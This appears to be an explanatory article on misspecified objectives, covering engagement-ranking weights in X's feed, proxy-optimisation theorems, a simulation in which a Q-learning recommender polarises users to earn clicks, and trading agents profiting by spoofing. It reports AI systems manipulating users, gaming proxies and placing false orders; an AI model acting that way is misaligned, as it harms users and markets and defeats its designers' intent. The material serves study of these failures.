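# Misspecified objectives in deployed AI: recommenders that maximise engagement and trading agents that maximise returns

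## How recommenders and trading agents are given their objectives

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders the items each user of an online service sees, such as posts in a social feed, videos in a queue or products in a shop. A trading agent is software that chooses and places orders in a financial market with little or no human approval of each order. Builders set each system to maximise a quantity, called its objective. A recommender's objective is usually engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits, because engagement brings in advertising revenue. A trading agent's objective is the return on the money it trades. Neither quantity covers everything that users, other traders or even the owners care about, and a system can sometimes increase its objective by influencing the people whose behaviour the objective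 depends on. Researchers and regulators disagree about why that happens and what to do about it.

### What an objective is

Most machine-learning systems get their behaviour from training. Engineers choose a statistical model with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a formula that scores the model's output. A learning algorithm then gradually changes the parameters until the score stops improving. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, calls this formula the objective function. Training lowers its value if it measures error and raises it if it measures reward earned over a series of actions.

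Either way, a computer has to be able to calculate the formula from recorded data, and what people want from a feed or a fund can rarely be calculated that way. Designers therefore use a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they want, such as watch time in place of benefit to the viewer.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

A large platform may have billions of items it could show a given person. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages in choosing what to show. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation does a quick, shallow search for items that look promising for this user. Ranking scores each candidate, and re-ranking adjusts the order for secondary goals such as variety.

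The objective sits in the ranking stage. X, the social network that used to be Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow its version term by term. X (2026) explains, in the document that accompanies the code, that candidates come from accounts the user follows and from a search across everyone else's posts. A neural network reads the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate, the probability of fifteen actions. Most of these are signs of interest, such as a like, a reply or a click. Four are signs of dislike: marking a post "not interested", muting its author, blocking the author, and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

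score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

The network is trained to estimate the probability of each kind of user behaviour, and people choose the weights that set how much each kind is worth. Weights are positive for signs of interest and negative for signs of dislike. Badly chosen weights produce a bad feed even if the network's estimates are perfectly accurate.

X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, the network in this release predicts about sixty things. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20, each second of viewing 0.004 and a report −234. These weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes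 is wrong. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the order of posts. The table applies the five weights to two invented posts.

| Prediction | Weight | Holiday photograph | Adds | Provocative claim | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 5% | 0.250 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
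| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 10 s | 0.040 | 20 s | 0.080 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.012 | 0.04% | −0.094 |
| **Score** | | | **0.148** | | **0.271** |

The provocative claim ranks higher even though it has less than a third of the predicted likes and eight times the predicted reports. It would stay ahead until its chance of being reported passed roughly 0.09%.

According to the same blog post, X adjusts some scores after computing the sum. It cuts the score of an author's second post to 62.5% and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. Moehring and colleagues describe other systems that build the weighting into the network. Designers assign a value to each kind of past behaviour, and the network learns to predict that value directly. Platforms change their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed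 us its algorithm*.

Advertising revenue can influence how a platform ranks posts even when the ranking formula contains only measures of engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time. None of the fifteen predictions in X's document concerns advertising, and X adds advertisements to the feed only after ranking the posts. But a platform that lives on advertising sells space between the posts, so its income rises with the number of people who visit and the time they stay. Moehring and colleagues add that longer use also yields data for targeting advertisements, which gives the platform another reason to seek engagement. Companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, so those teams have a strong reason to choose ranking weights that increase it.

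### From market data to profit

A trading agent reads a stream of market data, chiefly the order book, which lists the standing offers to buy and sell at each price. It also takes in recent trades and its own position, meaning the cash and securities it holds. It then chooses to trade at once at the going price, post an offer at another price and wait, cancel an earlier offer, or do nothing. Other traders fill some of its orders, prices move, and its holdings change in value.

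Many trading programs follow rules that people wrote by hand. Others learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise reward summed over a sequence of actions, and these need a number to learn from at each step. Trading firms seldom publish theirs. Research on such agents commonly uses some version of this:

reward = change in value of holdings − trading costs − λ × risk

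Trading costs include fees and the gap between the prices at which one can buy and sell. Risk may be the variance of recent returns, or the square of the position, so a holding twice as large counts as four times as risky. The designer picks λ (lambda), which sets how much profit the agent should give up for safety. If the agent holds 1,000 shares and the price rises by two cents, it gains $20. After subtracting $4 in fees and a risk term of $5, its reward for the step is $11. Doubling λ doubles the risk term and lowers the reward to $6, so training will favour smaller positions.

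The risk penalty protects the owner's capital, but the formula has no equivalent term for other people. In particular, it doesn't account for what the agent's orders lead other traders to believe, even though those traders can see the orders in the order book.

### Ideal, design and revealed specification

Rudner and Toner divide a system's specification into three levels. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of the objective that completely matches the designer's wishes. The design specification is the proxy that the designer builds in. The revealed specification is the behaviour that people observe once the system is deployed.

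Rudner and Toner's example for recommenders is the engagement objective at companies such as Facebook and YouTube. They presume that the ideal specification is to maximise engagement without radicalising any group of users. The design specification rewards time on the site or the probability of a click. If disinformation and extremist material hold some users' attention especially well, the revealed specification is a feed that serves those users such material. They say only that this last step "appears" to happen.

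For a trading agent, the ideal specification might be to earn money by forecasting prices well, within the law and without disrupting the market. The design specification is profit minus costs and a risk penalty. If the trained agent made its money by posting large offers and withdrawing them before anyone could accept, the revealed specification would be profit by any means available in the market.

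The ideal objective in this scheme is the one the designer wants. Rudner and Toner's example for social media still includes engagement, and a user might well choose a different ideal. They also acknowledge that a system with a well-specified objective can do harm, for instance because its designer doesn't care about it.

### Wrong terms, missing terms and two lookalikes

An objective is misspecified when it rewards something that its designer, or the people it affects, do not want. A weight on replies does this when the replies are hostile, because the weighted sum counts them the same as friendly ones. Moehring and colleagues point out that people comment on items they dislike as well as on items they like. A trading reward that values holdings at the latest price has a similar fault, since an agent with a large holding can raise its paper profit by buying a little more and pushing that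 price up.

An objective is under-specified when it omits an outcome that matters. X's published predictions do not include lost sleep, and the trading reward does not include whether other traders can still find someone to deal with. A system under such an objective will sacrifice these outcomes for any gain in the terms that are present. In Rudner and Toner's example of a robot that moves a mug, breaking nearby objects does not lower the robot's score unless the formula includes them.

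A bad term in an objective and a missing one often produce the same symptom. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) traces specification gaming, in which a system achieves its stated task in a way nobody wanted, to either fault. The repairs differ because a designer can correct a bad term by looking at what it rewards, while a missing term goes undetected until someone notices the damage.

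Goal misgeneralisation is a separate failure, in which a system learns the wrong goal although the objective was right. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that schedules meetings for a user who, before the Covid-19 pandemic, always met people in restaurants. When the user later asks for an online meeting, the chatbot tries to persuade the user that the restaurant is safe. The objective was "schedule meetings where the user prefers", but the chatbot had learned "schedule meetings at restaurants", which fit the training data equally well. One can distinguish this from misspecification by checking how the bad behaviour scores on the objective. It scores well when the objective is misspecified, whereas the chatbot's behaviour would have scored poorly.

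Machine-learning researchers also use "underspecification" to mean that many different models fit the training data equally well but behave differently in use. For example, two models might predict last month's clicks with equal accuracy, one from the topic of an article and the other from the punctuation of its headline. Their predictions will diverge once publishers change how they punctuate headlines. This can happen even when the objective is complete and correct, because the data do not determine which model training will produce.

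### What counts as manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of manipulation and set out four features that could be used to define it.

A system has an incentive to change a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. It might not act on that incentive if it has too little data or is not capable enough.

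Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects its objective. This definition makes no claim about a machine's mind. It is meant to separate a steady pattern from an accident, such as a harmful recommendation that comes up once while the system is trying options at random. Researchers have no settled way to measure intent. One test that Carroll and colleagues review, by Ashton, is whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited.

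Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. If they know about the influence, it is persuasion when they agree to it and coercion when they don't. Harm is the hardest of the four to assess because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For a feed, the comparison could be with a chronological list, a competitor's service or no service at all, and each choice implies a judgement about which changes in a person are bad.

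An example from Carroll and colleagues shows how the features combine. A recommender that maximises engagement might steer users into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already put in. The recommender has a clear incentive to do this, and users may not notice why they continue. Whether it harms them depends on what they would otherwise have done with the time.

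Carroll and colleagues report that financial regulators who work from broad principles treat market manipulation as behaviour that gives a false sense of real supply and demand, and hence of price. In spoofing, a standard case, a trader who wants to sell places large buy orders, intending to cancel them. Other traders read the orders as demand and bid the price up, and the spoofer then sells to them and cancels the orders. US law requires proof that market manipulation was intentional, while UK rules do not.

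This definition is better grounded than any available for feeds, because whoever places an order is supposed to be willing to trade, and one can ask whether they were. It is also narrower than "profit at other people's expense", because tacit collusion, in which rivals keep profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating, need not involve any false signal.

### Prediction now, planning later

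How far ahead a system optimises affects which of these incentives it has. A recommender that only predicts picks the item with the highest expected score now. One that plans by reinforcement learning picks the item that begins the best expected sequence,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, discounts later steps. The second kind can gain from a recommendation that scores poorly today if it leaves the user easier to engage tomorrow. Addiction, as Carroll and colleagues remark, cannot happen in a single step. Short-sighted systems have incentives of their own, since they can learn that anger or a sensational headline wins the next click.

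Many deployed recommenders mainly predict how users will respond to each item. X's published ranking formula, for example, scores each post from the user's history. It doesn't take the other candidate posts into account or include a term for later visits. Moehring and colleagues report, based on the companies' own disclosures, that Facebook and Instagram predict how likely users are to tap, watch or otherwise respond. TikTok predicts likes, comments and watching, but the two measures it ultimately tries to raise, retention and time spent, cover a longer period.

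YouTube has the best-documented interest in planning. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2019 talk by Minmin Chen that presented reinforcement learning at YouTube as a case study. They wrote in 2023 that YouTube, Meta and others seemed to be considering a switch to long-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait. Later engineering papers suggest that the switch is slow and incomplete. *RecoMind* (2025) describes the move from ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning as costly and risky for an industrial system, and proposes a way to make it in stages. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) still describes immediate feedback, such as clicks, as the typical target. Its own method applies reinforcement learning to retrieving candidates, so a platform could plan at one stage of its pipeline and only predict at the next.

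The companies' disclosures leave the present balance at most large platforms unclear. A system that doesn't use reinforcement learning may still effectively optimise for long-term results. Engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust their predictors, and Carroll and colleagues argue that if they keep the versions that raise long-run profit, this process can itself favour long-term strategies that no single model was built to plan.

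## The view that a narrow objective leads to manipulation

Many AI safety researchers attribute manipulative feeds and dishonest trading strategies to misspecified objectives. On this view, a designer writes an objective that covers only part of what people care about, and a capable system maximises it at the expense of the rest, even if nobody intends the harm.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He thinks an algorithm that maximises clicks does better by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by looking for items they like, because a predictable user clicks on more of what the system offers. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the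 Effective Altruism Forum that quotes the passage, calls the claim bold and surprising.

Russell's claim is about systems that change people. A system can also do harm without changing anyone, by neglecting what its objective leaves out, and the argument for this kind of harm needs fewer assumptions.

### Neglect

Suppose a recommender can show a user one of three items.

| Item | Predicted viewing time | Value to the user |
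|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | +2 |
| B | 6 minutes | +5 |
| C | 14 minutes | −3 |

A recommender that maximises viewing time shows C, which leaves the user worse off, and ranks B, the best item for the user, last. It would still show C if C's value were −300, because it doesn't use the last column in its calculation.

Adding the missing value to the objective helps only if its weight is large enough. If the designers could measure that value and scored each item as minutes + w × value, C would still rank first until w reached 0.8. A would then rank first, and B would do so only once w passed about 1.33.

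*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this kind of case into a general model. It describes the world as a list of attributes, and the principal, meaning the person who delegates the task, benefits from an increase in any of them. Resources are limited, so once the system has used up what is available, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The designer writes a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the system maximises that proxy. The model does not assume that the system is hostile, and the principal wants everything the proxy includes.

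Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total benefit is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention and limited screen space, they require that the squares of the four numbers add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. The table follows one possible path, with invented starting values.

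| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to the midpoint, the proxy and the total benefit rise together. At the start, giving up 0.01 of diversity frees enough attention to gain about 0.07 of revenue, which is a good trade. By the "later" row the rate has reversed, and gaining another 0.01 of revenue means losing about 0.07 of diversity. The system still makes the trade because diversity isn't in its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

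This pattern helps explain why testing can miss the problem. Rudner and Toner worry most about misspecifications that appear only over long periods or at large scale. A short trial of the feed in the table would cover only the period when everything improves.

### The theorem on incomplete proxies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which the loss from an incomplete proxy has no limit. For every number u, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least u to the principal must be compact. In this setting, that means the set includes its own boundary and every attribute is bounded within it. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

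When the condition holds and a proxy omits at least one attribute but rises with each attribute it includes, a system that fully maximises the proxy will leave the principal's benefit at or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proof starts from the feasible state with the highest proxy score among those worth at least u, which exists by compactness. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly and moving the freed resources to an attribute in the proxy raises the proxy score, since the omitted attribute never counted towards it. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A system that keeps raising the proxy therefore has to leave the set of states worth at least u, for any u.

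The condition is also necessary, because when it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy that a system could push as high as possible while the principal's benefit keeps returning to u or above.

How often would real problems satisfy it? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough, along with some technical assumptions. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra benefit from a small increase, divided by the extra resources the increase uses:

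sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the amount of the attribute and C measures resource use. The condition holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, if each attribute contributes separately to benefit and to resource use, and if each additional unit always uses at least some fixed amount of resources. Falling sensitivity is plausible for a feed, where the fifth hour of video in a day adds less than the first.

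The requirement that an omitted attribute can fall far enough is harder to meet. In the four-attribute feed, total benefit falls no lower than 14.1, because the squared limit makes negative diversity use up attention instead of freeing it. For the loss to be unlimited, an attribute must be able to keep getting worse, and its decline must keep making gains in the proxy possible. Losing sleep frees time for viewing, but only up to 24 hours a day. For most feeds, then, the model supports the more modest conclusion that beyond some point further optimisation hurts the user. Whether the user ends up worse off than with no recommender depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall and how well off the user was to begin with.

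### Influence on the source of the reward

In both examples, the system responded to people as they already were. The argument about influence concerns systems that get more reward by changing the person or the price that the reward depends on.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse this with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The simplest route to reward in their diagram is:

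recommendation → recorded clicks → reward

Designers want the system to use this route, since it earns reward by showing people things they already want to read. But clicks also depend on interests that the system doesn't observe. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob's friends were in the cover photographs. The system's records of the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Reading can also change a person's interests, so the diagram needs another route:

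recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → reward

Researchers on causal incentives say that a system has an "instrumental control incentive" over anything that lies on a causal path from its decisions to its reward, meaning that changing that thing could increase the reward. A recommender can increase its reward by changing a user's interests only if it can shift them in a direction that produces more clicks.

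Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender can learn "user tampering" if shifting users' interests would raise its expected reward. It exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what it would have learned to recommend through the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests. The definition doesn't require secrecy or harm, so it covers more than most people would call manipulation. For example, a music service would be tampering if it introduced listeners to jazz because jazz fans skip fewer tracks.

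Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* that the incentive to manipulate users exists even in a single interaction. People read a post before they decide whether to like it, so a post that makes them emotional may be more likely to get a like. Ward and colleagues think the effect is stronger over longer interactions, but they say it is unclear whether current systems are manipulative.

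### When changing the user pays

Suppose a recommender maximises a user's total viewing time over some number of days. Neutral items hold the user for 5 minutes a day and provocative ones for 4, but after ten days of provocative items the user acquires a taste for them and watches for 9 minutes a day.

| Days counted | Neutral throughout | Provocative throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 × 5 = 60 | 10 × 4 + 2 × 9 = 58 |
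| 13 | 13 × 5 = 65 | 10 × 4 + 3 × 9 = 67 |
| 30 | 30 × 5 = 150 | 10 × 4 + 20 × 9 = 220 |

Provocation reduces viewing by a total of 10 minutes over the first ten days and then increases it by 4 minutes a day, which makes up the loss halfway through the thirteenth day. With the same objective and the same user, a system that optimises over 12 days therefore stays neutral, while one that optimises over 13 days provokes the user.

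Even the 12-day planner is close to choosing provocative items. If the user saw one day of them, perhaps because the system was trying things at random, the planner would need only nine more days. Continuing would then produce 9 × 4 + 3 × 9 = 63 minutes over the next 12 days, compared with 60 for going back to neutral items.

If a daily discount factor γ replaces the fixed horizon, neutral items are worth 5/(1 − γ) in total and provocative ones are worth (4 + 5γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ). Provocative items are worth more if γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.2, which means γ is above roughly 0.85.

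Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Suppose a person has two possible sets of preferences, and a system can switch them permanently from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, every optimal strategy includes the switch once the horizon is long enough, because any loss from switching occurs once and the gain continues. The required horizon may be very long. If provocation raised viewing to only 5.01 minutes a day instead of 9, the system would have to look more than 1,010 days ahead.

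Another of their examples shows why asking users what they think may not reveal the problem. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he rates the first one a system shows him −100. Once he becomes a believer, he rates each further one +100. A system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans over three or more steps. Bob then sincerely approves of his feed, although before his conversion he wanted never to see such material, even if he came to believe it. No single strategy is best by both his earlier and his later standards.

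Adding the missing value to the objective, which was the remedy for neglect, isn't enough to prevent manipulation, because the system can also change how satisfied users say they are.

### A simulation of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning algorithm would find such a strategy. Their simulated service made 30 political recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earned one point per click. Its only information was how many items from each source it had shown and how many of them the user had clicked.

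They created five users. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. The "moderate left" user began with a 30% chance for left-wing items, 25% for centrist and 10% for right-wing. Two right-wing users mirrored these, and a centrist user had a 40% chance for centrist items and 20% for each side.

The simulation also included a polarisation effect, inspired by Christopher Bail and colleagues' research on political polarisation on social media. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user received an item from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on items from their own side was multiplied by a random factor averaging more than 1. A cap of 75% stopped any user from clicking on everything.

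The service learned by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest estimate. Industry mostly uses versions built on neural networks. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the basic version because it provably converges on the best strategy, whereas a neural network might settle on a harmless strategy even if tampering would earn more reward.

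After training, they ran 10,000 test episodes with each user. The service treated the four partisan users in much the same way. It spent roughly the first quarter of each episode finding out which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked. By then the user was more partisan, and for the rest of the episode the service mostly recommended articles from the user's own side.

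The unpopular articles came early because the service then had more recommendations left to make up for the lost clicks. The strong left user has a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing article and a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing one, so showing the right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks. With 20 recommendations still to come, the service recovers that loss if the article raises the user's chance of clicking left-wing items by more than 1.5 percentage points, but with only three to come, the rise would have to be more than 10 points.

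The service could not shift the centrist's preferences, so it recommended what that user already liked. It left out opposing articles where they would have had no benefit, which supports the reading that it had learned to use the polarisation effect. The same three phases appeared with partisan users it had never encountered in training, and retraining from scratch repeatedly led to the same strategy.

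Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder strategy, which recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then stayed with the source that had done best. It was much safer than the algorithm that polarised its users, and it earned about as many clicks. They find this worrying because the algorithm settled on polarisation for so little gain. The result is also somewhat reassuring, because in this simulation a designer who noticed the polarisation could have forbidden it and lost little engagement.

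The experiment shows that an ordinary algorithm will find and use a way of changing people if one exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans built such a way into their model of polarisation, which they say is greatly simplified, so the experiment can't show that one exists outside the model.

### Why known fixes may not carry over

Researchers had already proposed remedies for a related problem, reward-function tampering, in which a system alters the rule that scores its results. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these remedies don't work for recommenders, because a recommender can change its users without changing the scoring rule. A click earns one point both before and after the user is changed, so protecting the rule doesn't prevent the manipulation.

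Several of the proposed designs also work only if the hidden quantity they protect does not affect what the system observes next. In a recommender, that quantity is the user's interests, which affect every click. The designers could remove click history from the system's records, but then the system could not learn which recommendations succeed.

A more promising design would model the user's preferences at the outset and reward the system for the engagement that this model predicts, whatever the user actually does. The system would then get no extra reward for changing the user. But the model would go out of date, so someone who became interested in politics for their own reasons would still see very little about it. Updating the model solves this but restores the incentive to change the user, unless the designers can separate the changes a person would have made anyway from those the system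 caused. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that earlier work by Micah Carroll and others makes progress on this problem, but that more work is needed.

Ward and colleagues find a similar fault in penalising a system for any difference between a user's preferences and what they would have been without the system. The system avoids the penalty by keeping preferences where they would have been, so it may discourage new interests.

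Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that user tampering is an inevitable risk wherever an algorithm can learn how one recommendation affects the success of later ones and its designers define success as engagement. The causal diagram supports this as a claim about incentives, but it can't show how large the risk is, because that depends on how easily recommendations change real people.

### The same structure in a market

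A trading agent's profit depends on prices, and prices depend on what other traders believe. The route that corresponds to user tampering is:

orders → other traders' beliefs → price → profit

Suppose an agent has 1,000 shares to sell and the highest bid is $20.00. By spoofing with large buy orders, it gets other traders to raise their bids to $20.05 before it sells. A reward based only on profit is 0.05 × 1,000 = $50 higher than for an honest sale, with no deduction for the extra $50 the buyers paid.

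Adding trading costs and a risk penalty to the reward formula barely changes the result. Cancelled orders lead to no trades, so they add no trading costs unless the exchange charges for cancelling. The risk penalty falls as the agent sells its shares, just as it would in an honest sale.

The profit objective does discourage false orders in one way, because somebody may accept an order before the agent cancels it. Suppose the agent then had to buy 5,000 shares that fell by five cents, so it lost $250 instead of gaining $50. False orders would still be profitable on average if the chance of this were below one in six. A regulator's fine would deter the agent only if the designers included it in the reward.

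Researchers have used simulated markets to test whether agents learn such tricks when rewarded only for profit, but the incentive to use them follows from the arithmetic. Manipulation also takes much less foresight in trading than in a feed, because a false order can pay off as soon as other traders react to it, while the user in the 13-day example took ten days to change.

### What the argument assumes

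The argument from neglect depends on strong optimisation. If item C were missing from the three-item feed, the recommender would choose A, which is worse than B but still good for the user. It picks C only when the pool of candidates is large enough to include such an item and its predictions are accurate enough to find it. Rudner and Toner expect misspecification to do little damage as long as machine learning is used only in simple, tightly limited applications.

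Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that the system drives its proxy to the maximum. Real training never does, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives three reasons: models can't represent every possible strategy, data are finite, and engineers stop training before it reaches the optimum. The theorem therefore describes a limit, and nobody knows how close a given feed is to it.

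Maier and colleagues also review mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on when optimising a proxy further begins to do harm. If options with exceptional true value are more common than options with an exceptional gap between proxy score and true value, the highest scorers will mostly be good, and further optimisation keeps helping. If exceptional gaps are more common, the highest scorers will mostly have inflated scores, and true value can fall while the proxy rises. For a video feed, the outcome therefore depends on whether the videos people watch longest are unusually good or just unusually hard to stop watching.

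The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions. Nobody can check in advance which case applies, because that would require a formula for true value. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI. A recommender chooses from a much narrower range of actions, and their argument doesn't establish which case applies to recommenders.

A recommender also needs a long horizon to benefit from influence that works slowly, and many deployed recommenders mainly predict the user's next response. But shortening the horizon does not reliably prevent manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that looks only one step ahead and always chooses clickbait, because it counts the immediate click but not the user's later disappointment. A longer horizon would account for that disappointment and remove the incentive, but it would also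 make slower forms of influence possible, because their later gains could outweigh any early losses. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of influence.

Finally, the argument requires the proxy to conflict with the omitted values. If item C had a value of +8, the recommender would serve the user perfectly while still ignoring what was good for them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly prove that if a system can raise its proxy without changing any omitted attribute, and the proxy assigns the included attributes the same value as the principal does, each gain in the proxy is a real gain. They also show that people can avoid the loss by continuing to revise the objective, which is part of the case for controllability.

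The proxy can also conflict less with users' interests if harmed users leave. In the 13-day example, if more than four in nine users quit once provocative items had changed them, average viewing would fall from 9 minutes to below 5, and provocation would not be worthwhile over any horizon. Maximising engagement would then protect users to some extent, but only from harms that drive them away. Someone who loses sleep to a feed and returns every evening still raises its score. Experiments on real users are the best evidence of how often engagement and benefit diverge in this way.

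## Two views on which the objective was not a mistake

On the specification view, a feed is harmful because its designers mistakenly wrote down an objective other than the one they intended. Two groups deny that there was a mistake. Critics of the advertising business, many of them economists, think the engagement objective matches what a platform's owner wants and that the harm falls on other people. Defenders of the platforms think the objective comes close to what users want, since users choose what to watch. Both arguments have counterparts for trading agents.

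### A gain for the owner and a loss for others

Suppose a change to a feed's ranking would earn the owner $1 million a year and cost users $3 million in lost sleep and wasted time, valued at what they would pay to avoid them. Only the $1 million enters the owner's profit, so the owner makes the change and society ends up $2 million worse off. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality.

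If a change to the ranking would cost three million users a dollar each, they could in principle pay the owner $2 million not to make it, and both sides would gain. But nobody has much reason to organise the collection, and most users will never hear of the change.

A system perfectly aligned with its owner would make the change too, and might do more harm than a clumsy system that missed the opportunity. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, therefore distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. They complain that much writing on AI alignment refers to "our" goals without specifying whose goals they are.

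Korinek and Balwit say that an AI system imposes an externality when it affects people without their agreement and without compensating them. Social alignment requires giving these effects their proper weight, not necessarily eliminating them. If the ranking change earned $4 million and cost users $3 million, a planner who simply added up gains and losses would approve it.

Adding up gains and losses does not settle every case. Korinek and Balwit describe two corporations with competing AI systems, where each improvement by one company takes customers from the other. Society accepts those losses because competition benefits consumers. Similarly, the law permits a trading agent that forecasts prices well to profit at the expense of slower traders. In the earlier spoofing example, the seller gained $50 and the buyers lost $50, so the objection to spoofing has to rest on a norm against false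 orders, or on further harms, such as traders withdrawing their offers because they no longer trust the order book.

Society also has no complete ranking of outcomes that engineers could give to a machine. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method of combining people's preferences produces one, except letting one person decide everything. They rely instead on choices that nearly everyone agrees on, such as saving lives.

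### The case against the advertising model

In the Chicago Booth podcast episode *Why We Should Tax Digital Advertising*, the economist Paul Romer compares digital advertising to pollution. The damage he has in mind includes the collection of invasive personal data and the loss of trust and goodwill between citizens. He counts the incentive to maximise engagement among the advertising model's problems.

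Acemoglu and Johnson reach a similar conclusion in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024). They reject more competition, the usual remedy for a dominant company. According to MIT Sloan's summary, they argue that splitting Meta into Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram would leave each part's incentives unchanged.

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of a platform that mixes entertainment with advertisements. Some users think the advertisements are more informative than they are, so they buy too much of the advertised product. Their extra demand raises its price, which hurts the users who were not misled. Both groups do worse than they would if the platform charged a subscription. Competition does not remove the loss, because in the model digital advertising weakens competition among platforms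 as well as among advertisers. The harm comes from misleading advertisements and higher prices, so the model is a more direct argument against funding platforms through advertising than against ranking by engagement.

Other writers apply the idea to the feed. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, describe lost autonomy, poor health and political damage as externalities of competition for attention. They say that few authors make this link explicitly, but those who do include Puig on online polarisation, Carnovale and Ramirez on harm to mental health, and Verveer on foreign influence campaigns and incitement to violence. Much of the health evidence that Belgroun and colleagues cite is correlational, and they acknowledge a continuing debate over whether compulsive use of social media is a true addiction, but they argue for acting anyway as a precaution.

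*Platform-Driven Hate Speech* (2026) treats hateful content like an infection. Its rate of transmission is

β = β₀(1 + φγ)

where β₀ is the rate without help from the platform, γ is the amount of amplification the platform chooses, and φ measures how strongly amplification affects the spread. If φγ is 0.5, hate spreads at one and a half times its basic rate. In this model a platform that maximises profit amplifies more than is good for society, and a tax on amplification corrects this. Requiring the platform to disclose what it does may not be enough, because disclosure puts no price on the harm. The formula assumes that amplification spreads hate, so the model can show how a tax would work if that is true, but not whether it is true.

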